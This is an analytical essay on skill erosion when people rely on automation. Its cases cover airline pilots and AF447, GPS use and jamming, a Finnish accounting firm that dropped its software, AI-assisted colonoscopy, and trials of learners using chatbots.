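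French courts have also disagreed about responsibility. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. According to Airways' *Air France Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" because they could have dealt with the icing and the inadequate pilot training sooner. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) contrasts this with the accident report's focus on the pilots. Both companies are appealing the verdict, and Airbus (2026) notes that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019. The court and the BEA both found that the pilots' training had not prepared them for what happened, though they differ in emphasis.

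### Accident rates under automation

The A330 belongs to the generation of airliners with the best safety record. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives this generation, in which computers limit how far a pilot can push the aircraft, a ten-year average of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the previous generation. Over the roughly 35.2 million flights made in 2025, the newer jets' rate would produce one or two fatal accidents, compared with four or five at the older jets' rate.

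The difference is even larger for loss of control in flight, the kind of accident that destroyed Flight 447. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that the newer generation's rate of fatal accidents of this kind is 91 per cent lower, with none in the past decade. Airbus has an interest in these figures because it sells such aircraft, and airlines that can afford new jets may also train their crews better. The older jets also had autopilots and navigation computers, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of adding more automation.

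Progress has been slower recently on a broader measure that includes propeller aircraft and non-fatal accidents. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, almost the same as the ten-year average of 1.31. Still, fatal accidents have fallen so much over the long term that pilots' fading skills are very unlikely to have caused more deaths than automation has prevented.

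In the decades this record covers, automatic systems usually failed in one aircraft at a time, so the record is weak evidence of how crews would cope if thousands of them lost the same system at once. Satellite navigation could fail in this way, because aircraft, ships and drivers all depend on the same few sets of satellites.

### Satellite navigation and spatial memory

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. The American system, GPS, is the best known. Most people now use it for spoken directions in the car, which leave them little reason to remember the route.

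The neuroscientists Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot published the most widely cited study of the effects of GPS use in 2020. They asked 50 regular drivers about their lifetime use of GPS and tested how well they learnt to navigate virtual mazes without it. Heavier users tended to do worse. *Cognitive Debt* gives the correlations as −0.20 to −0.22. If that is right, GPS use accounts for less than 5 per cent of the differences in the drivers' performance, and correlations that small could easily arise by chance in a group of 50.

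Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. Thirteen people are far too few to establish that GPS use caused the decline, although *Cognitive Debt* says the follow-up confirmed it. One or two unusual drivers could produce such a pattern, and Dahmani and Bohbot had not randomly assigned drivers to use GPS or do without it. When they checked, however, they found no sign that the heavier users had turned to GPS because they thought they had a poor sense of direction.

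In a 2024 meta-analysis, Laura Miola and colleagues found that people who used GPS more tended to know their surroundings less well and to rate their own sense of direction lower. Most of this evidence is correlational too, so the link may exist partly because people who get lost easily use GPS more.

An experiment published in 2008 by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues gives clearer evidence of a more limited effect. Some participants walked through an unfamiliar area with a GPS device, and others used a paper map or had first been shown the route. The GPS users walked further, stopped more often and afterwards drew poorer sketches of the routes. They had learnt less about that area, but they may have been as good as ever at learning a new one without GPS.

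For most drivers a failure would be a nuisance, because they could follow road signs or ask for directions, but the captain of a tanker in a narrow strait has less room for error.

### Interference with satellite signals

Signals from navigation satellites are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out, which is called jamming. In spoofing, the transmitter sends false signals that make receivers show the wrong position or time. Either one can affect every receiver within range at once, which makes it a correlated failure. Spoofing is often harder to notice because the display still seems to be working.

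Jamming and spoofing have become much more common near wars. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* cites increases since 2023 of 67 per cent in reported jamming incidents and 193 per cent in reported spoofing. Some of the rise may come from crews learning to recognise and report the problem.

During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime analysts Windward counted nearly a thousand ships a day with disrupted signals in and around the Persian Gulf. Nearly all carried on safely. Ships' officers can also fix their position by using radar, taking bearings on landmarks or comparing the depth of water with the chart. Two tankers, the *Front Eagle* and the *Adalynn*, did collide near the Strait of Hormuz that month. Many reports linked the accident to the jamming, but the United Arab Emirates attributed it to a navigational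 misjudgement aboard one of the ships. A month earlier, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and analysts suspected that false signals had led it off course. In an open letter in January 2026, governments around the Baltic and North Seas urged shipping companies to ensure that crews could navigate during an outage.

Airliners have several backups for GPS. They carry inertial systems, which work out a position by measuring the aircraft's own movements, and their crews can use ground beacons or ask air traffic controllers for directions. These backups are not always independent of GPS. In September 2023, crews flying near Iraq reported that spoofed GPS signals had also disrupted their inertial systems, which took corrections from GPS. Some crews had to ask controllers where they were.

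Airports can lack a backup too. Finnair stopped flying to Tartu, Estonia, for a month in 2024 after two flights turned back, because aircraft needed GPS for the approach there. It resumed flights once the airport had an approach that worked without satellites. The pilots had not lost any skill, and more practice would not have helped them land.

Reports of individual incidents can be unreliable. In August 2025 the European Commission said that jamming had affected an aircraft carrying its president, Ursula von der Leyen, to Plovdiv in Bulgaria. Journalists initially reported that the pilots had circled for an hour and resorted to paper maps. But flight-tracking data showed that the journey took about nine minutes longer than planned and that the aircraft had reported good satellite reception throughout.

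### Fallbacks kept on purpose

Regulators have tried to keep pilots in practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked airlines to encourage hand-flying when conditions were suitable, and its European counterpart gave similar advice. Airlines could decide how far to follow it. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA could not say how often airline pilots flew by hand. Since 2019, US rules have required simulator practice in recovering from stalls, flying with unreliable airspeed readings, and flying arrivals and departures by hand.

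There is reasonable evidence that practice preserves handling skill. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator and found that those with less recent practice and training flew less precisely. This fits Tatel's finding that occasional practice slows the loss of accuracy.

Practice improves the mental skills less if it always takes the same form. In Casner's study, pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest the reason is that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested a remedy on 20 pilots. Half practised a set of problems in a predictable order, and the rest practised varied problems they could not predict. The second group did better in a later surprise test. The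 sample was small, but the result supports the BEA's recommendation after Flight 447 that training should include surprise.

Nobody yet knows how many accidents these measures have prevented. 2025 was only the second year, after 2020, in which IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents. Better stall protection in newer aircraft may have contributed more to this than training did, and such accidents are so rare that a single year without one is weak evidence of improvement.

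The US Naval Academy dropped required training in celestial navigation, or finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015 because of concern about attacks on GPS. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject and helped design the new lessons, so the Navy did not have to rebuild the skill from books. The first revived course lasted only about three hours, enough to introduce the method but not to make anyone good at it. A practised navigator with a sextant, an accurate clock and a clear sky can find a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is good enough in mid-ocean but useless for entering a harbour. The Navy has published no trial showing how well its crews would manage without GPS.

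Ground-based signals are much easier for the crew to use. eLoran, a modern version of a Second World War radio system, sends powerful low-frequency signals from tall masts, and a receiver calculates its position from them much as a GPS set does. In 2008 British and Irish lighthouse authorities jammed GPS around one of their own ships, the *Pole Star*, off the Yorkshire coast. Alarms went off on the bridge and some equipment showed false positions, but the eLoran receiver kept working. Britain nevertheless shut down its eLoran service at the end of 2015, after neighbouring countries decided to close their transmitters. The government announced funding for a new network ten years later.

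The FAA is keeping about 590 of its VOR beacons as a backup to GPS. It plans the network so that an aircraft that loses GPS over the mainland United States will be within 100 nautical miles of an airport where it can land without GPS. The plan also depends on crews being able to navigate by the beacons, and all but one of Casner's pilots made a significant error when they tried to do this.

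## Accountants and endoscopists after their software was removed

Casner's pilots lost their navigation computer in a simulator. Accountants at a Finnish firm lost a program they relied on while they were still responsible for their clients' tax reports. Doctors at four Polish clinics had AI help on some days but not on others. The accountants' and doctors' cases show how trained people performed without a tool they had grown used to, though neither was a planned experiment on skill loss.

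### The Finnish accounting firm

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm of nearly 1,000 people that does other companies' accounts. Part of its work is fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things a company uses for years, such as buildings and machines. Each year the accountant writes off part of each item's cost, which is called depreciation.

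This is unusually difficult in Finland because a company may write off different amounts in its own accounts and on its tax return. Suppose it writes off €20,000 a year for a machine in its accounts but only €15,000 for tax. Someone has to record the €5,000 difference each year and carry it forward. If nobody does so for three years, the two sets of figures are €15,000 apart, and it becomes hard to find out why.

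The firm's accountants did most of this by hand until 2008, when it bought a specialised program. They entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program calculated both sets of figures. It also filled in a copy of the tax form and drafted answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. One accountant simply pasted these answers into her replies. By this account, the firm used the program for seven years. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), says it was more than a decade.

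Managers dropped the program in 2015, although it had never failed, because they wanted the whole company to use one standard accounting system. The new system had no functions specific to fixed assets, and the managers did not realise how much the accountants had come to rely on the old one. The accountants had a chance to say what they needed, but they did not know everything the program did. One of the functions left out, which someone had dismissed as a "luxury feature", turned out to allocate the differences between accounting and tax depreciation.

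The accountants now had to work out depreciation in spreadsheets. One who had been at the firm for 15 years said she felt unsure how. The colleague the firm had made responsible for keeping up with the rules disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why figures in the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been allocating the differences. In the 2018 account, the accountants noticed the mismatch themselves after about a year. In both accounts, the errors had been building up for months before anyone at the firm understood them.

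To correct its accounts, the firm hired consultants from the company that had made the program. The consultants traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports, which the staff believed saved the firm from penalties. The accountants then had to learn to do the work themselves. They compared their calculations with old records they could still open in the program, studied its manual and the tax rules, and worked through example cases together. Managers sent them on outside courses, which were now compulsory, and had them write manuals for future staff. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change.

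The firm recovered partly because the supplier still had the skill and was willing to sell it. The firm also had time, since accountants can correct an old balance sheet. If the program's maker had gone out of business, the firm would have had to look elsewhere for accountants who still did the work by hand.

Some of the accountants had never learnt to do the work without the software. The 2018 account describes one who had not done fixed-asset accounting before the program arrived, a case of never-skilling. She had learnt to operate the program, and while it was available her work looked much like that of a colleague who had once done the calculations by hand.

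The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Nobody tested the accountants before or after. The work had been slow and unpopular before 2008, so their complaints in 2015 do not prove that they had become worse at it. The missing allocations are stronger evidence, because the accountants had overlooked a necessary part of a job they were legally responsible for.

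### How the skill faded unnoticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a causal model based on a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge called "shifting the burden". A quick fix relieves a problem but weakens the lasting solution. A tired person who drinks coffee instead of sleeping more, for example, feels better for a while but comes to need more coffee. At the firm, the problem was a tedious task. The lasting solution was to become good at it, and the program was the quick fix. The model then runs in a loop:

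1. *Reliance.* The accountants hand the task to the program, which saves them a lot of work at once.
2. *Complacency.* The results are reliably correct, so the accountants come to assume that all is well.
3. *Less awareness.* They stop following what the program does with the figures they enter.
4. *Less upkeep of competence.* They put less effort into learning the rules. One accountant paid little attention in training sessions because the program would take account of any change in the law anyway.
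5. *Weaker checking.* They send its reports to the tax agency without examining them.
6. *More reliance.* The accountants forget what they knew and miss what has changed. Doing the task by hand would now be even harder, so they have more reason to leave it to the program.

The third, fourth and fifth of these happen at the same time, and all of them follow from automation complacency. Complacency is a way of behaving, so a person can be complacent without having lost any skill. An accountant who stops checking reports in January could probably still check one in February, but after several years without checking any, she may no longer be able to recognize a mistake.

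In a second loop, the program made the department more productive, so the managers saw no reason to insist on training. The firm had appointed one person to attend outside courses and pass on what she learnt, but it only encouraged the others to go and never assessed what they knew.

Nobody noticed the decline because the usual signs of competence were good. Reports were correct, and the tax office asked fewer questions than before. But the program produced those results, and they would have looked the same whether or not the accountants understood them. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think having them available may even have encouraged the accountants to rely on the program, because they felt they could look things up if they needed to. The head of the department, who knew fixed-asset accounting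 well herself, was surprised when she asked where some figures in a tax report came from and an accountant said they came from the program's report.

A question like hers would have been an easy test at any time in the previous seven years. Skill is hard to measure directly, so Rinta-Kahila and colleagues similarly suggest that managers check whether people can still explain what the software is doing and whether they examine its results.

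The model plausibly explains one firm's history. Professional accountants who reviewed it found it relevant to their own work, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues built it from the same interviews that it explains, and it does not predict how quickly skill fades. A better test would compare firms that kept the same program with similar firms that dropped it. The accountants are also hard to blame, because the program did the job better than they had, as Bainbridge's reliable machines did, and their complacency did the firm no harm until managers took the program away.

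### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Doctors' work in colonoscopy is easier to measure. An endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI detection systems analyze the video the doctor sees and mark anything that looks like a growth.

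Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well 19 endoscopists performed without AI. Each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the system came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the doctors alternated between working with and without it.

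The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after AI arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. Before AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

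The most dangerous findings showed no sign of a fall. The doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a real change. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, was surprised by the results and suspected that overreliance on AI partly caused them.

### Other explanations for the fall

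The confidence interval allows for chance, but not for other things that changed between autumn and winter. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from those of AI.

The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, but the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which would raise it. Age alone does not explain the 6-point fall in the rate well. The doctors found adenomas in 14.8 per cent of patients under 60 and 35.6 per cent of older ones, a gap of 20.8 points. The share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points (6.0 ÷ 20.8) to produce that fall, far more than a three-year drop in the median suggests. The reason for the examination may matter more, but the clinics had no record of it for 35 per cent of patients before and 40 per cent after.

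The clinics' workload also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. People from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have spent less time looking, but the study had no data on inspection times.

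Case selection could also have had an effect. The AI was switched on or off by date, but if staff booked higher-risk patients for AI days, there would have been fewer adenomas to find on the other days. Nobody has shown that staff did this.

The results with AI add to the doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 AI-assisted colonoscopies, or 25.3 per cent, which is also below the original 28.4 per cent. If AI raises detection and the doctors had only become worse at working without it, the rate with AI should have risen above the original. We would expect detection to fall both with and without AI if the patients had changed. It could also have fallen in both cases if the doctors had become less attentive in general.

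Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors still did nearly half of the colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without AI after it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and feel less responsible for what they see. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking growths. If the doctors had formed a habit of waiting for a marker, the Polish result would reflect complacency that carried over to days without AI, and they might recover much faster than someone who had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma.

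Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI and found only this study. The review lists trends over time, changes in patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations for the fall.

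van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept that the doctors changed but question whether this was bad. When a tool takes over part of a job, people may put their effort into other parts. An endoscopist who spends less time scanning for growths might do more to expose hidden folds of the bowel or to judge which growths matter. In their view this becomes unsafe if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend regular practice without it and separate records of performance with and without it. The second proposal would also help to test their own idea, because the Polish data do not show whether the doctors got better at anything else.

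In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill after they removed the AI. (Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.) They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not require laboratory results.

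Among the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. But by the final phase the less experienced doctors had been in the study for nearly two years on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm caused by AI.

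For experienced doctors, the study's best estimate is a loss of about one percentage point, but it does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The confidence interval extends to odds 24 per cent lower than before AI, which would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the doctors in their own study had stopped. They suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) provides some evidence against this explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so colonoscopies were done with and without it over the same three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. *Author commentary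 on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. But the study was not randomised, and growing experience over the three years could again have masked a loss.

So far, one study has found a fall and two have not. All three have weaknesses that could make their results misleading. A convincing trial would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, then test both groups unaided on similar patients.

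### How often would the AI have to be off?

Suppose that the Polish fall was real and that AI caused all of it. Using AI could still be worthwhile if it helped doctors enough while it was on. Let *g* be the gain in the detection rate when the AI is on, *l* the loss when it is off, and *f* the share of colonoscopies done without it. The two balance when (1 − *f*)*g* = *fl*, which gives

*f* = *g* / (*g* + *l*)

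If the AI is off more often than this, the clinic finds adenomas in fewer patients than if it had never adopted AI.

The loss, *l*, is 6.0 points. Estimates of the gain, *g*, vary a lot. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which combines 48 trials, finds that the system used in Poland raises the detection rate by 26 per cent, or 7.4 points from a starting rate of 28.4 per cent.

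Gains are smaller in routine practice. For *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which American veterans' hospitals would receive AI. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the 42 hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the 97 without it, a gain of 4.9 points relative to the hospitals without AI. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, an analysis of 17,604 colonoscopies, found a difference of only 2.2 points.

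| Evidence for the gain | Gain with AI on (points) | Share without AI at which gain and loss balance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pooled trials | 8.1 | 57% |
| Trials of the system used in Poland | 7.4 | 55% |
| American veterans' hospitals | 4.9 | 45% |
| 17,604 colonoscopies | 2.2 | 27% |

A clinic that does 1,000 colonoscopies a year would find adenomas in 284 patients if it never adopted AI. If AI raises its detection rate by 4.9 percentage points, and it does 900 colonoscopies with AI and 100 without, it would find them in about 322 (900 × 33.3% + 100 × 22.4%). The advantage disappears if it does about 450 of the 1,000 without AI. A one-week outage would be far too short to cancel the year's benefit, and many patients could wait until the system was working again. If the clinic lost AI for good, the extra detections from each year of use would offset about ten months at the lower rate, so the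 overall effect would depend heavily on how quickly its doctors regained their skill.

The break-even point is very uncertain, ranging from 32 to 75 per cent across the confidence interval for the Polish loss, with the gain held at 4.9 points. The trials may also exaggerate the gain. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, the unaided colonoscopies in a trial are a poor baseline. If this decline accounted for 6.0 of the 8.1 points, the true gain would be 2.1 and the break-even share would drop from 57 to 26 per cent. The American comparison is less open to this objection because its control hospitals had not received the devices.

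The Polish clinics' own figures are even less favorable to AI, because detection with the system on was 3.1 percentage points below the rate before AI was introduced. If AI caused that fall too, overall detection would have been lower than before however often the clinics used it. The table combines the Polish loss with a gain measured elsewhere, which assumes that something other than AI lowered detection when the system was on.

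Adenomas also differ in importance. In the analysis of 17,604 colonoscopies, AI mainly helped doctors find very small growths and made no difference to how often they found advanced ones. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors there found more large adenomas without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. However, GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports an analysis of American health records in which patients had nearly half the rate of interval cancers, those that appear between examinations, compared with earlier practice. This comparison with an earlier period has the same basic weakness as the Polish one, though its result favours AI.

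### What endoscopists think

The American veterans' study included a survey of 124 endoscopists. About 78 per cent liked using the AI and a quarter worried about relying on it too much, according to GI & Hepatology News. Some feared new doctors would get too little training in spotting growths for themselves, according to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. An editorial published with the study warned that AI could hide gaps in trainees' skills until it was removed.

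These answers show what doctors expect, but they are not evidence that anyone's skill has declined. People can badly misjudge the risk, sometimes by worrying too little. When Rinta-Kahila and colleagues asked one of the Finnish accountants whether she had worried about relying on the program while she had it, she answered, "no worries whatsoever".

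## Students and programmers who learn with AI

The experienced Polish endoscopists risked losing a skill they already had, but a student who starts algebra with a chatbot may never acquire the skill. To test for this, researchers measure *unassisted performance*, which is how well someone does a task without the tool or helper they had been using. In a typical trial, they randomly assign some learners to work with AI and others to work without it, then test everyone unaided. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally able at the start.

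Never-skilling takes years, so a low score after one lesson is at most an early sign of it. Many of these trials last an hour or two, and the longest exposure in the trials below is a university term.

### Mathematics at a Turkish school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known trial, at a large high school in Turkey, and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, another with a version that gave hints written by teachers and held back the answer, and the rest without AI.

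KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on the test that followed. Students with the guided tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems, and their test scores matched those of students who practised without AI.

These figures are relative to students without AI. If one of those students solved 10 practice problems and scored 60 on the test, a typical student with the plain chatbot would have solved about 15 and scored 50, and one with the tutor would have solved about 23 and scored 60. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both AI groups were far ahead, much as correct reports reassured the head of the Finnish accounting department.

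The 2024 version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* suggests that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice, and that those who succeeded did worse on their own. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who rely on the tools in this way may not build the basic skills they need to use them well later. The trial supports the first part of this concern, that they may not build basic skills. It covered only four sessions, so it cannot show whether the students caught up.

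The tutor's hints prevented the harm, but the students who had them learnt no more than those who practised alone.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Adults who learn at work have more experience to draw on than schoolchildren. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for asynchronous programming. Asynchronous programs can do other work while they wait for something, such as a reply from a server.

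The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half of them had an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write the complete code if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on how Trio works, what pieces of code do and why some of them fail. By the account of Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points, so the published figures don't quite agree.)

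The AI saved little time, partly because some users spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

The groups differed most on debugging, or finding out why code fails. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, so they got more practice at debugging. Shen and Tamkin focused the quiz on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because programmers need these skills to check code written by AI. They left out code-writing questions so that syntax errors would affect the scores less.

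Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and identified six ways of using the AI:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
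| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Weighted by group size, the average was 33 per cent for the twelve people in the top three rows and 69 per cent for the twelve in the bottom three, who did about as well as the programmers without AI. That suggests people can use a chatbot and still learn. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better at programming.

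The same uncertainty affects a much larger study. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Nothing stops people from using AI there, so Yao checked who later qualified for supervised contests that forbid it. The pattern is consistent with the idea that programmers who add AI to their practice still qualify, while those who use it instead of practising do not. But the programmers chose how to use AI, and stronger ones may simply use it differently.

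Shen and Tamkin had difficulty getting a comparison group to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did so after stricter warnings, so the researchers moved to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings.

Most of the junior developers interviewed in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than reading, research, and trial and error. One expected never to be "as good at programming as someone who grew up without artificial intelligence". In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues which library to choose or how to implement something. They still asked about business rules and overall system design. These are impressions, and nobody tested the developers, but they show how juniors could have fewer chances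 to pick up tacit knowledge even in a firm that keeps its experts.

### Three experiments on giving up

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked whether AI also makes people quicker to give up. They ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans, whom they recruited online and paid a flat fee. In each, some participants had a chatbot based on GPT-5 for the first set of problems and then lost it without warning. In the first two experiments, the chatbot had the solutions in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the answer. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, and Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a measure of giving up.

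In Experiment 1, 354 participants did 12 fraction problems, either with AI or alone, and then three more without AI. The AI group solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, while the group that had worked alone solved 74 per cent. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

The researchers' exclusion rule probably inflated this gap. To remove people who could not do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But someone with AI could pass that check by copying answers. This rule and a separate attention check together reduced the AI group only from 191 to 185, but the other group from 163 to 120.

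A rough calculation shows how much the difference in dropout could matter. If the AI group had lost people at the same rate as the other group, about 50 would have left instead of six, so some 44 weaker solvers may have stayed in. Suppose those 44 solved 10 per cent of the final problems and the other 141 solved 74 per cent, the rate expected if AI had done them no harm. The group's average would then be 59 per cent, close to the 57 per cent observed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and designed the second experiment to remove it.

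In the second experiment, 667 people took a short test on easy fractions before any of them had access to AI, and the researchers used that test to decide whom to exclude. They lost 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the other group. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and took it away before the final problems, so that both groups had something removed from the screen.

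The gap was much smaller in the better-designed experiment. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the other group 77 per cent. Each person had three problems, so this is one extra failure for every five or six people. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), and it was similar among people who had solved all three easy problems. The AI group skipped 10 per cent of the problems and the other group 7 per cent, which is not a significant difference. The experiment therefore supports a small loss of performance on fractions, but not a general rise in giving up.

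Experiment 3, the last one, had 201 participants. They answered five questions about short texts, either with or without AI, and then three more unaided. The AI group got 76 per cent of the final questions right, compared with 89 per cent for the other group. The AI group also skipped more questions, 8 per cent compared with 1 per cent, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Exclusions were fairly even between the groups, and the gap remained when the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size. This is better evidence of reduced effort than the fractions results, though it comes from 168 people and three questions.

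All three tests came immediately after the AI was taken away. Some participants may have been annoyed at losing it, or unwilling to work hard for a flat fee after an easy 15 minutes. The people without AI had also just practiced more. Either explanation could account for the results without any lasting change in how people think.

### Why asking for hints may not be the cause

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The 61 per cent who mainly wanted answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the group without AI. This difference alone does not establish that asking for answers caused the harm or that hints are safe.

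But people chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints. Someone who finds fractions tedious is more likely to ask for the answer and to skip a problem later. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but that test had only three easy problems, so it was a poor measure of patience.

Such differences probably mattered, judging by the remaining 37 people, who had access to AI but reported not using it. They solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent in the group that never had access. Both groups had worked without AI, so AI use cannot explain the gap. More likely, people who choose not to use an available chatbot are unusually able or keen. If so, the people who asked it for answers would have tended to score below average even without access to it.

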